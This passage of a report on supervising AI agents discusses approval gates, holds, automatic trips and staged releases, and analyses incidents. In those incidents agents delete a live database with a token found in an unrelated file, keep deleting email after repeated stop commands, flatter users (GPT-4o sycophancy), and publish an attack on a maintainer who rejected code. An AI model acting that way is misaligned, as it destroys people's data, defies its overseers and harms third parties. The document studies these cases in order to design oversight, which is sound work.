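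### Payment protocols for AI agents

In 2025 several companies published protocols that let an agent show a seller or bank that a person has authorised it to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records called mandates. A buyer who is present signs the exact purchase, while one who will be absent signs conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent can give the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay for online services, typically in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

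Signed conditions and restricted tokens limit what an agent can spend, and the buyer can withdraw them or let them expire before the agent pays. After that, reversal depends on the payment method. A card buyer can ask for a refund or a chargeback, and a signed mandate may help settle a dispute about what the buyer authorised. The buyer can recover an x402 payment on a blockchain only if the seller sends a refund.

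A mandate also cannot show that the agent chose well. If the brewery authorises payments of up to €5,000, the agent can pay a criminal €4,900 without exceeding the limit.

### The assessment for the supplier-payment agent

The brewery pays by instant transfer, and its finance manager reviews the payments at 9 a.m. each working day. She confirms a supplier's bank details by calling a number already on file. The table gives the assessment for each kind of action.

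| Action | H | U | D + R | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €5,000 to a confirmed account | 10 seconds | About 30 days, until the supplier's next invoice | Up to 3 days + 1 hour | Review afterwards |
| Pay more than €5,000 to a confirmed account | 4 hours, with a hold | Uncertain, because a supplier may be slow to return a large sum | A few minutes + 3 hours | Monitor and interrupt |
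| Pay a new or changed account | 10 seconds | None if the recipient is a criminal | At least 20 minutes | Approval gate |
| Make many payments in a short time | Seconds to minutes | Uncertain | Up to 3 days + 1 hour | Automatic trip |
| Change a limit, switch off the name check or pay in cryptocurrency | Seconds to minutes | None | Too long | Prohibition |

For larger payments, the agent sends the manager a list at noon with each invoice beside its order. A separate program releases the payments at four o'clock unless she cancels them, and waits until the next working day if she is away. Most invoices are due in 30 days, so a four-hour hold makes almost no difference. New or changed accounts come up about three times a week, and approving each one takes her a ten-minute telephone call, or about half an hour a week in total.

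The automatic trip has two parts. First, a program outside the agent's control blocks any payment that doesn't match an unpaid invoice, which also stops most duplicates. Second, the agent can draw only on a separate account that has no overdraft and that the manager tops up to €100,000 each working morning.

A daily limit of €100,000 on the main account would protect the brewery less than the separate account does. An agent that went wrong just after Friday's review could use the limits for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday before anyone looked again, and send €400,000. With the separate account, it can send at most €100,000. If the brewery could tolerate a loss of only €40,000, the manager could top the account up to €40,000 twice a day, which would still cover an average day's payments.

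The brewery also needs to name someone to read the agent's warnings and a deputy for days off. Either should be able to withdraw the agent's bank access without first finding out what went wrong. They can put a €1 payment on the noon list and then withdraw access, to test whether this also stops payments already waiting for four o'clock.

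## Deletions, software updates and model releases

The brewery could limit its losses to the balance of one bank account. Losses from deletions and software releases often have no such limit, because one tool call can erase a company's whole database or send faulty code to every customer.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, it kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane gives the PocketOS founder's account of how an AI agent deleted that database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

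| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, is doing a routine task in a test environment. It meets a login problem and decides to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It finds an access token in an unrelated file. |
| Nine seconds | One call to Railway deletes the volume that holds the live database, along with the backups stored in it. |
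| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X. |
| Saturday | People arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup, and Crane helps customers to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data. |
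| Sunday | Crane announces that Railway has restored the data. |
| By Tuesday | Railway delays such deletions by 48 hours. |

Nobody could have reacted in time to prevent the deletion. Someone watching the agent's screen would have had nine seconds to read the command, realise that it concerned the live database, and act, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Even stopping the agent within those nine seconds might not have helped, because Railway's servers had already received the call.

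The deletion also caused a later harm that people did have time to prevent. The rental firms needed their records on Saturday morning, many hours after Crane raised the alarm. If Railway had restored the database on Friday evening, customers could have collected their cars as usual.

The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but this written rule was not enough to prevent the deletion. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of the error's cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

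### Whether the data could be recovered

Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered. In his first post, Crane wrote that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. He had confirmed the recovery by the time Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back.

The published accounts leave some doubt about how long the recovery took. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. But Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper to the public alert on Friday. The recovery took more than 30 hours from that alert, and most of that time passed before the right people started work on it.

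Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails, but customers could not count on these backups. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion on April 13 had been immediate and permanent. When estimating U, a supervisor should include only recovery methods that the provider promises or that staff have tested.

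### Which change would have been enough

Railway's website already had the protection that PocketOS needed. Abdelwahab writes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that only an administrator could delete a volume there. The system then emailed the administrators and gave them 48 hours to cancel. But the agent used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, and the API deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation.

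Abdelwahab's simplified code shows how this kind of delay can be bypassed. The program deletes the volume immediately if a request does not specify a delay or lacks details such as the user's identity. A safer program would delay every deletion unless an authorised person had requested immediate deletion.

Any of four changes could have saved the database:

| Change | Effect on the time available | Likely result |
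|---|---|---|
| A 48-hour delay before erasure | U becomes 48 hours. | Crane, who noticed within ten minutes, cancels the deletion. |
| A nightly copy held by another company | U lasts as long as the copy. | PocketOS restores everything except that day's changes. |
| Approval by a person | H starts only after the approval. | The person refuses, provided that the request shows which database the agent would delete. |
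| A token that can only manage web addresses | None is needed. | Railway rejects the call. |

Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. He suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent that can find a volume's identifier can probably type its name too. His other suggestions, such as confirming by text message or email, would work better as long as the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox.

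The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that Railway gave no warning that it could delete volumes. He describes every Railway token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS needed a token that limited the kinds of action it allowed, but most of the narrower tokens he lists limit the projects in which a token works, so one for the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

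Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volume deletions made through the API now wait 48 hours, like those made on the website. That is ample time to notice a mistaken deletion when a database's customers complain within minutes, but it may be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the month, or for administrators who are away from Friday evening until Monday morning.

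A delay can also mislead whoever ordered the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume that stayed on Railway's list. The success message left out the 48-hour delay, so meirelon thought the command had failed and repeated it. An agent that made the same mistake might look for another way to delete the volume, so the message should include the time when the deletion will take effect.

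Backups can fail for other reasons too. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* described the loss of a Swedish programme's finished edit. The broadcaster attributed the loss to human factors and a failed backup but did not fully rule out AI.

### An owner who saw the deletion happening

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, noticed her agent's error while she could still limit the damage. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to wait for her permission. It started deleting them. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes a screenshot of the messages she sent from her phone:

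| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | She asks what the agent is doing. |
| 6:01 pm | She tells it not to do that. |
| 6:02 pm | She tells it to stop and do nothing. |
| 6:03 pm | She tells it to stop again, in capitals. |

The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the computer. The agent stopped only when she ended all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

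D was short enough for Yue to intervene while emails remained, but R was more than three minutes because her first commands had no effect. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If they were right, she could have stopped the agent sooner, but someone in a hurry is unlikely to recall the exact wording. A button on her phone that withdrew the agent's access to the mailbox would have been more reliable because it would not have depended on how the agent interpreted a message.

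Yue had tested the agent on a small practice inbox, where it followed her instruction. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and the condensed version left out the instruction. The practice inbox, like T2's one-litre reactor, was too small to reveal the danger.

Yue's emails were probably easier to recover than Crane's database. The agent's commands referred to trashing messages, and according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, users have 30 days to recover messages from Gmail's trash. If Yue's messages went there, U was 30 days, even though she could not stop the agent from her phone.

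Noticing a deletion quickly does not always prevent large losses. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim, in a post that has since disappeared, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files. The deletion also damaged the project's version history, which the developer had kept in the same place as the files.

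### Stopping the CrowdStrike update and undoing it

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent customers' computers a file with new patterns to look for. Computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines.

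CrowdStrike's review traced the fault to the type of rule in the file, which could use 21 pieces of information when the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never had to read that place. One of the new rules did check it, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files was written as if all 21 would be available, and it passed the file. Staff also trusted the new file more than they should have because the earlier ones had worked.

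Withdrawing the file protected the computers that had not yet received it. If the others had crashed at a steady rate, about 109,000 a minute, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have left about 1.1 million to repair instead of 8.5 million.

The corrected file did much less for computers that had already crashed. Some downloaded it after one or more restarts. For many others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. At 15 minutes each, repairing 1,000 computers would take 250 hours of work. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

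R was therefore 78 minutes or less for stopping the error but could be ten days or more for undoing it. Undoing it took longer because CrowdStrike normally sent corrections over the internet, and the error had disabled the computers that needed to receive them. Much of the harm done in the meantime remained after the computers were repaired. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, and its passengers could not recover the time they lost.

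CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent files with new attack patterns to everyone at once to protect customers quickly. After the failure, the company began sending these files to a small group first and widening the release as each stage succeeded. It also gave customers more control over when and where they received the files. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected computers, the faulty file would have disabled at most 85,000 before the next stage. The fault would have been easy to catch because the computers crashed soon after loading the file. Knight Capital's staged installation did not reveal the fault in its software because nobody had yet used the faulty function.

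### Withdrawing a hosted model

When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can replace it for everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. D + R, measured from the start of the release to the end of the withdrawal, was about five days.

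OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the first stage of a release can reveal only the faults that somebody measures. A longer trial might not have revealed the problem, because people often approve of flattery, so sycophancy can look like an improvement when approval is the measure.

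The withdrawal stopped the model from producing more such replies, but it could not reverse what users had already done in response to earlier ones, and OpenAI did not know who had acted on them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. In one widely shared exchange, the model praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. Someone who followed such encouragement could have come to harm before Monday.

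### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. A developer that publishes the weights can later delete the copy it put online, but not the copies others have downloaded. The period in which the release can be undone (U) therefore ends, for practical purposes, once someone who intends to keep or share the weights has copied them.

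Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people continued to share copies.

People who want to treat open release as a special case argue that a developer cannot correct a mistake once the weights are released. If a hosted model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can block such requests or withdraw the model. Users of downloaded weights can ignore a corrected version and retrain the model to remove its refusals for a small fraction of what it cost to create. The developer also cannot see how they use it, so D may be very long. New techniques may make the model more capable after its release, so even careful tests beforehand can underestimate the harm.

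Opponents reply that irreversible actions, such as publishing a textbook, are not necessarily harmful. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors should consider marginal risk, the additional harm that open weights make possible compared with existing tools such as search engines and closed models. It found too little research to determine the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring the risks of open weights and did not recommend restricting them at that time. Its advice depended on what models could do then, and models have since become much more capable.

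Permanence also has benefits. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. A business that depends on open weights does not lose its product when a developer withdraws a hosted model. Outsiders can study the weights and find faults that the developer missed.

Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further harm but does not undo harm that has already happened, so opponents can cite GPT-4o as evidence that hosted release is not fully reversible either. A developer cannot prevent further harm from copied weights in this way. That difference justifies stricter checks before an open release when a model could cause severe harm, but it is a poor reason to restrict a model that adds little to what people can already do.

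Developers can learn about some of a model's risks before an irreversible release. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published the weights of four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse between releases. Each release was permanent, but the most capable version came last. A developer can also offer a hosted model for several months before publishing its weights. Hosted use will not reveal every risk, because outsiders usually cannot retrain the model as freely as they could with the weights.

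### The assessment for an agent that deploys code

Suppose a company runs the lending software for 2,000 public libraries, which each make about 30 loans an hour, for a total of 60,000. An AI agent writes and deploys fixes to the software. Every failed loan sends an error message to an engineer, who can restore the previous version and almost always does so within an hour.

The company releases each new version in stages. A program that the agent cannot change moves the release to the next stage after six hours if the engineer has found no fault. The last hour of each stage is reserved for her response, which leaves five hours for a fault to appear.

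| Stage | Libraries | Loans in five hours | Rarest fault it will probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 (1%) | 3,000 | 1 loan in 1,000 |
| Second | 200 (10%) | 30,000 | 1 loan in 10,000 |
| Third | 1,000 (50%) | 150,000 | 1 loan in 50,000 |
| Full release | 2,000 (100%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last column is the number of loans divided by three. If a fault affects one loan in 1,000, the company should expect three failures in 3,000 loans. The chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the stage will reveal the fault about 95% of the time. Shortening the first stage to two hours would leave one hour for detection and 600 loans, enough to reveal only faults that affect at least one loan in 200.

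Without stages, a fault affecting one loan in 1,000 would appear after about a minute, but another 60 loans would fail during the hour the engineer took to respond. In the first stage, the fault would take an average of an hour and 40 minutes to appear, and on average less than one more loan would fail while she responded. D is longer with the staged release, but the total harm is much smaller because so few libraries have the new version.

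Even an hour is too long for a fault that stops every loan, so a separate program restores the old version if more than 5% of loans fail over two minutes. In the first stage, this would limit the damage to about 20 loans, compared with 600 if the engineer took an hour.

Each of the three stages lasts six hours, counted only while the libraries are open and an engineer is on duty. Without this rule, a release that reached 20 libraries late on Friday could reach all 2,000 by Monday before anyone had read an error message. The full release takes 18 hours, or a little over two working days. For an urgent security correction, the engineer can shorten the first stage to 30 minutes and then release it everywhere. Thirty minutes is long enough to reveal a crash, but the company accepts that it will miss rarer faults.

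Some faults go unnoticed for much longer. If a new version records the wrong return date, every loan appears to succeed, and the first complaint may come three weeks later when a reader receives a fine. The company therefore compares a sample of return dates from the first stage with the dates the old version would have produced.

Other actions need different supervision:

| Action | H | U | D + R | Supervision |
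|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new version of the lending software | 6 hours for libraries outside the first stage | 30 days, while the company keeps the old version | Up to 5 hours + 1 hour | Monitor and interrupt, with an automatic trip |
| Change how the database stores loans | Seconds | 10 minutes, after which restoring a copy would erase more than 10,000 new loans | Minutes + 1 hour | Approval gate |
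| Update the self-service machines in libraries | Minutes | No fixed deadline, but a machine that cannot start needs a visit | Minutes + 1 hour to stop the release, and days or weeks to repair the machines | Approval gate, then the same stages |
| Delete a database or backup, or change the stages | Seconds | None that the company can rely on | Too long | Prohibition |

As with the CrowdStrike update, a fault in the self-service machines may have to be repaired in person. If each library's repair takes two hours, including travel, a fault that stops the machines in the first 20 libraries would take 40 hours to fix, while the same fault in all 2,000 would take 4,000. The company should therefore practise the repair on one machine before the first release.

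## Messages and publications

A message's most important effects are on its readers, who learn something, may copy it or pass it on, and may act on it. Deleting the text reverses none of this, whereas a company can restore an earlier version of its software because it controls the machines that changed. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put disclosure to outsiders in R4, their class for irreversible actions.

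How much the sender can repair depends partly on whether the message was false or merely private. Suppose a laboratory's AI agent emails 30 people that a technician broke a microscope, when in fact a power cut damaged it. The laboratory has three remedies:

- A retraction withdraws the statement. It tells readers not to rely on it and, if the laboratory also removes the text, keeps it from new readers. It does not say what really happened, so some people may go on suspecting the technician.
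- A correction says what was wrong and what is true. It can repair the beliefs of the readers it reaches, and it can prevent harm if they have not yet acted.
- An apology accepts responsibility towards the person harmed. It may repair the technician's relationship with the laboratory, but her colleagues will still blame her unless they also receive a correction.

If the agent had instead revealed that the technician was pregnant, none of these would restore her privacy. The message would contain nothing false to correct, and asking recipients to disregard it would only draw attention to it.

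### How quickly people act on a message

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, measured reply times between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users who had each sent the other at least five replies. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% came within a day. The mean was over 19 hours, but it is a poor estimate of H because a few extremely slow replies raised it.

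Harm can begin before anyone replies, because people read a message before they answer it. The figures also leave out everyone who read a message and never answered. On the other hand, these pairs wrote to each other regularly, and strangers may be slower to reply. Replies also took longer when messages arrived at night or at the weekend. The data are more than ten years old, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly people respond today.

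If a message reveals a secret to several people, H depends on the fastest reader. Suppose an agent writes to five people who will all reply, each with an even chance of doing so within 47 minutes. If they act independently, the chance that none replies in that time is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

People who fall for phishing emails act faster still. DomainTools, a security company, cites a median of 21 seconds from opening such an email to clicking its link, and another 28 seconds to enter data. NINJIO's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which summarises the telephone company Verizon's latest report on data breaches, gives a median of under 60 seconds from the email to the entry of a password. These figures cover only the people who were fooled, and criminals write their emails to make people hurry. Ucar's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports a median click rate of 1.4% when organisations sent their staff imitation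 phishing emails. Still, if an agent sends 1,000 customers a link to the wrong payment page and 1.4% of them use it, 14 people will be affected, and some may have entered their details within a minute of opening the email.

Gmail lets users cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after they press "Send" by holding it before delivery. That is long enough for someone who notices a missing attachment while pressing the button, but not for a supervisor who learns about an agent's email from a notification they read 20 minutes later.

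### A false report from the White House

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and used it to claim that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Carrier Management (2013), the tweet appeared at 1:07 pm, and investors and companies that scanned Twitter for news picked it up almost at once. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports about 4,000 retweets in less than a minute. The Dow Jones index of share prices fell by 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, the Press Herald reported.

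At 1:11 Dataminr, a company that analyses tweets, warned its clients that the account had probably been hacked. It based the warning on a tweet from a reporter in the White House basement. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12. Prices returned to normal after about five minutes, according to GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2013).

H was therefore a few seconds, partly because some of the first readers were trading programs. AP issued its denial in about five minutes, which was quick given that it first had to discover it had lost control of its account, but prices had stopped falling about three minutes before the denial. The 1:12 denial cannot have started the recovery, since Carrier Management reports that prices were already recovering by 1:11. Earlier tweets from reporters may have helped. Journalists in the building could see that nothing had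 exploded, which made the message easier to check than most false messages.

Reuters estimated that the fall reduced the value of the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, by $136.5 billion, according to KQED. Most of this was a paper loss that disappeared when prices recovered, but anyone who had sold shares in the meantime had a real loss. Some owners had placed stop-loss orders, which sell shares automatically when their price falls to a set level. An investor whose order sold 1,000 shares at $49.50, and who bought them back at $50 ten minutes later, would have lost $500 to other traders.

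A stop-loss order is meant to limit losses by selling automatically when the price falls to a set level. Here, such orders turned a temporary fall into permanent losses for their owners, and the extra sales pushed prices down further. According to wwwondering's *Tweeting triggers turmoil* (2013), the New York Stock Exchange and the SEC declined to comment on whether the trades would stand. Only cancelling the trades could have restored the sellers' shares, but that would have taken away the buyers' gains.

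### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. On February 11 the agent published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. It then replied to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison, 2026).

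Shambaugh therefore noticed the attack easily. He spent hours that day drafting a reply, but he could not take the post down. The agent's anonymous operator could have stopped the agent, but was hardly supervising it. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says that they did not review the post before it appeared. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was in effect giving the operator a chance to intervene, and the operator declined. After the agent reported the criticism of its post, the operator told it to "act more professional" but did not stop it, and it ran for six days after the attack.

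Nobody has verified this statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% probability that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% probability that a person only pretended to be an agent. He relies partly on a record of the agent's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. The operator's role matters when choosing a control, because an approval gate could have stopped the attack only if the operator did not want it.

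The agent later published an apology, but sources disagree about whether the attack was taken down. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* says it was, while Shambaugh, writing after the operator came forward, says it stayed up after the apology. Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack* reports that the post was gone but a saved version remained accessible in the site's history.

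Some readers had already believed the attack. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than to his reply or the original discussion. The count was informal, and people who comment may differ from those who only read. Shambaugh also worried about other agents finding the post. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he suggests that a person might ask him about it or look up the discussion, and wonders what another agent would do.

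The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and said that the story had not met its standards. The retraction was meant to protect Shambaugh, but it came without a correction, and he reports that some people wrongly took it to mean that the attack had not happened as described. He asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. By then the site had admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and the reporter had apologised.

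Shambaugh also asked GitHub, the website where the agent had submitted its code, not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted a public record. Deletion can remove evidence a victim needs to answer an accusation, so an organisation that takes down a harmful message should keep a private copy.

### How well corrections work

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for false information that keeps affecting people's reasoning after a correction. In a typical experiment, participants read about a warehouse fire. Some read that the warehouse contained flammable materials and later that it did not, while a control group never reads about such materials. The experimenters then ask everyone about the fire and count how often the answers rely on the false detail.

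*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, the false information still had a small effect after it was corrected, with a correlation of about 0.05.

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 corrections in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The corrections reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

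Corrections work fairly well on people who read them. Researchers can make sure that everyone in an experimental group reads a correction, but many readers of a public post never see one. If a correction reaches 60% of the people who believed a false post and convinces 80% of those it reaches, it convinces 48% of the believers overall and leaves 52% misled. An email is easier to correct because the sender knows the original recipients, though not the people they forwarded it to.

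People can also keep disliking someone after they learn that an accusation against that person was false. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found that damaging claims about political candidates continued to affect participants' attitudes towards the candidates even when participants accepted the correction. Someone in Shambaugh's position could convince every reader that an accusation was false and still have a worse reputation than before.

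### The assessment for a research leader's correspondence

The research-group leader in Baum and colleagues' example needs an agent that answers routine messages promptly without leaking a manuscript. Suppose the agent writes 60 messages a day and she reviews them in 15-minute sessions at 9 am, 1 pm and 5 pm on working days.

| Message | H | U | D + R | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or move a meeting that is at least two working days away | Until the meeting | Until the meeting | Until the next review + 15 minutes + 1 day for the recipient to see the correction | Send at once, review afterwards |
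| Decline an invitation, answer a student's question or remind a co-author | 5 working hours, with a hold | Uncertain, because the recipient may act on the message | Up to 4 working hours + 15 minutes | Hold for 5 working hours |
| Send unpublished work, discuss someone's performance, or write to a journalist or mailing list | Minutes | None for a disclosure | Up to 64 hours + 15 minutes | Approval gate |

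The two-day rule for meetings allows for the weekend. If the agent sends a wrong time just after Friday's last review, the leader will not see it until Monday morning, almost 64 hours later. Allowing the recipient a day to read her correction brings D + R to about 88 hours. The meeting must be at least 96 hours after the message, so she has about eight hours to spare. Kooti and colleagues' figures suggest that a day is enough for most people, but she should phone anyone who has not acknowledged the correction within a day.

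The second group can do harm as soon as someone reads the message. A student who receives a mistaken refusal may miss a deadline or ask someone else to supervise a project, but waiting half a day for the answer usually does little harm. The hold counts only the hours from 9 am to 5 pm on working days, and the count pauses if the leader misses a review, so every message waits through at least one review. Seeing the refusals together can also help her notice that most are going to students.

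Nobody can undo the effects of messages in the third group, so the leader has to see the full text, the attachments and every recipient before she approves one. If there are five a day and each takes three minutes, she spends 15 minutes a day on them. Reviewing all 60 messages with the same care would take three hours a day and soon lead to approval fatigue.

A separate program can sort messages into groups using simple rules. The agent should not do this itself, because an agent that misjudges a message may also misjudge its group. Messages go out at once only if they use a fixed template with spaces for a name, date, time and room, which limits what they can disclose. A message needs approval if it has an attachment, more than ten recipients or an address outside the leader's contacts, or if the agent or the program flags it as sensitive. All other messages wait, and the leader should read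 them in full because the program will miss some sensitive messages to familiar people.

Some messages need a response in less than five hours. If a student writes that they are in danger, the agent should alert the leader and a deputy by phone and immediately send a prepared reply with emergency contacts. The agent has no access to the group's website or social media accounts, because some people who see a public post may never see a later correction.
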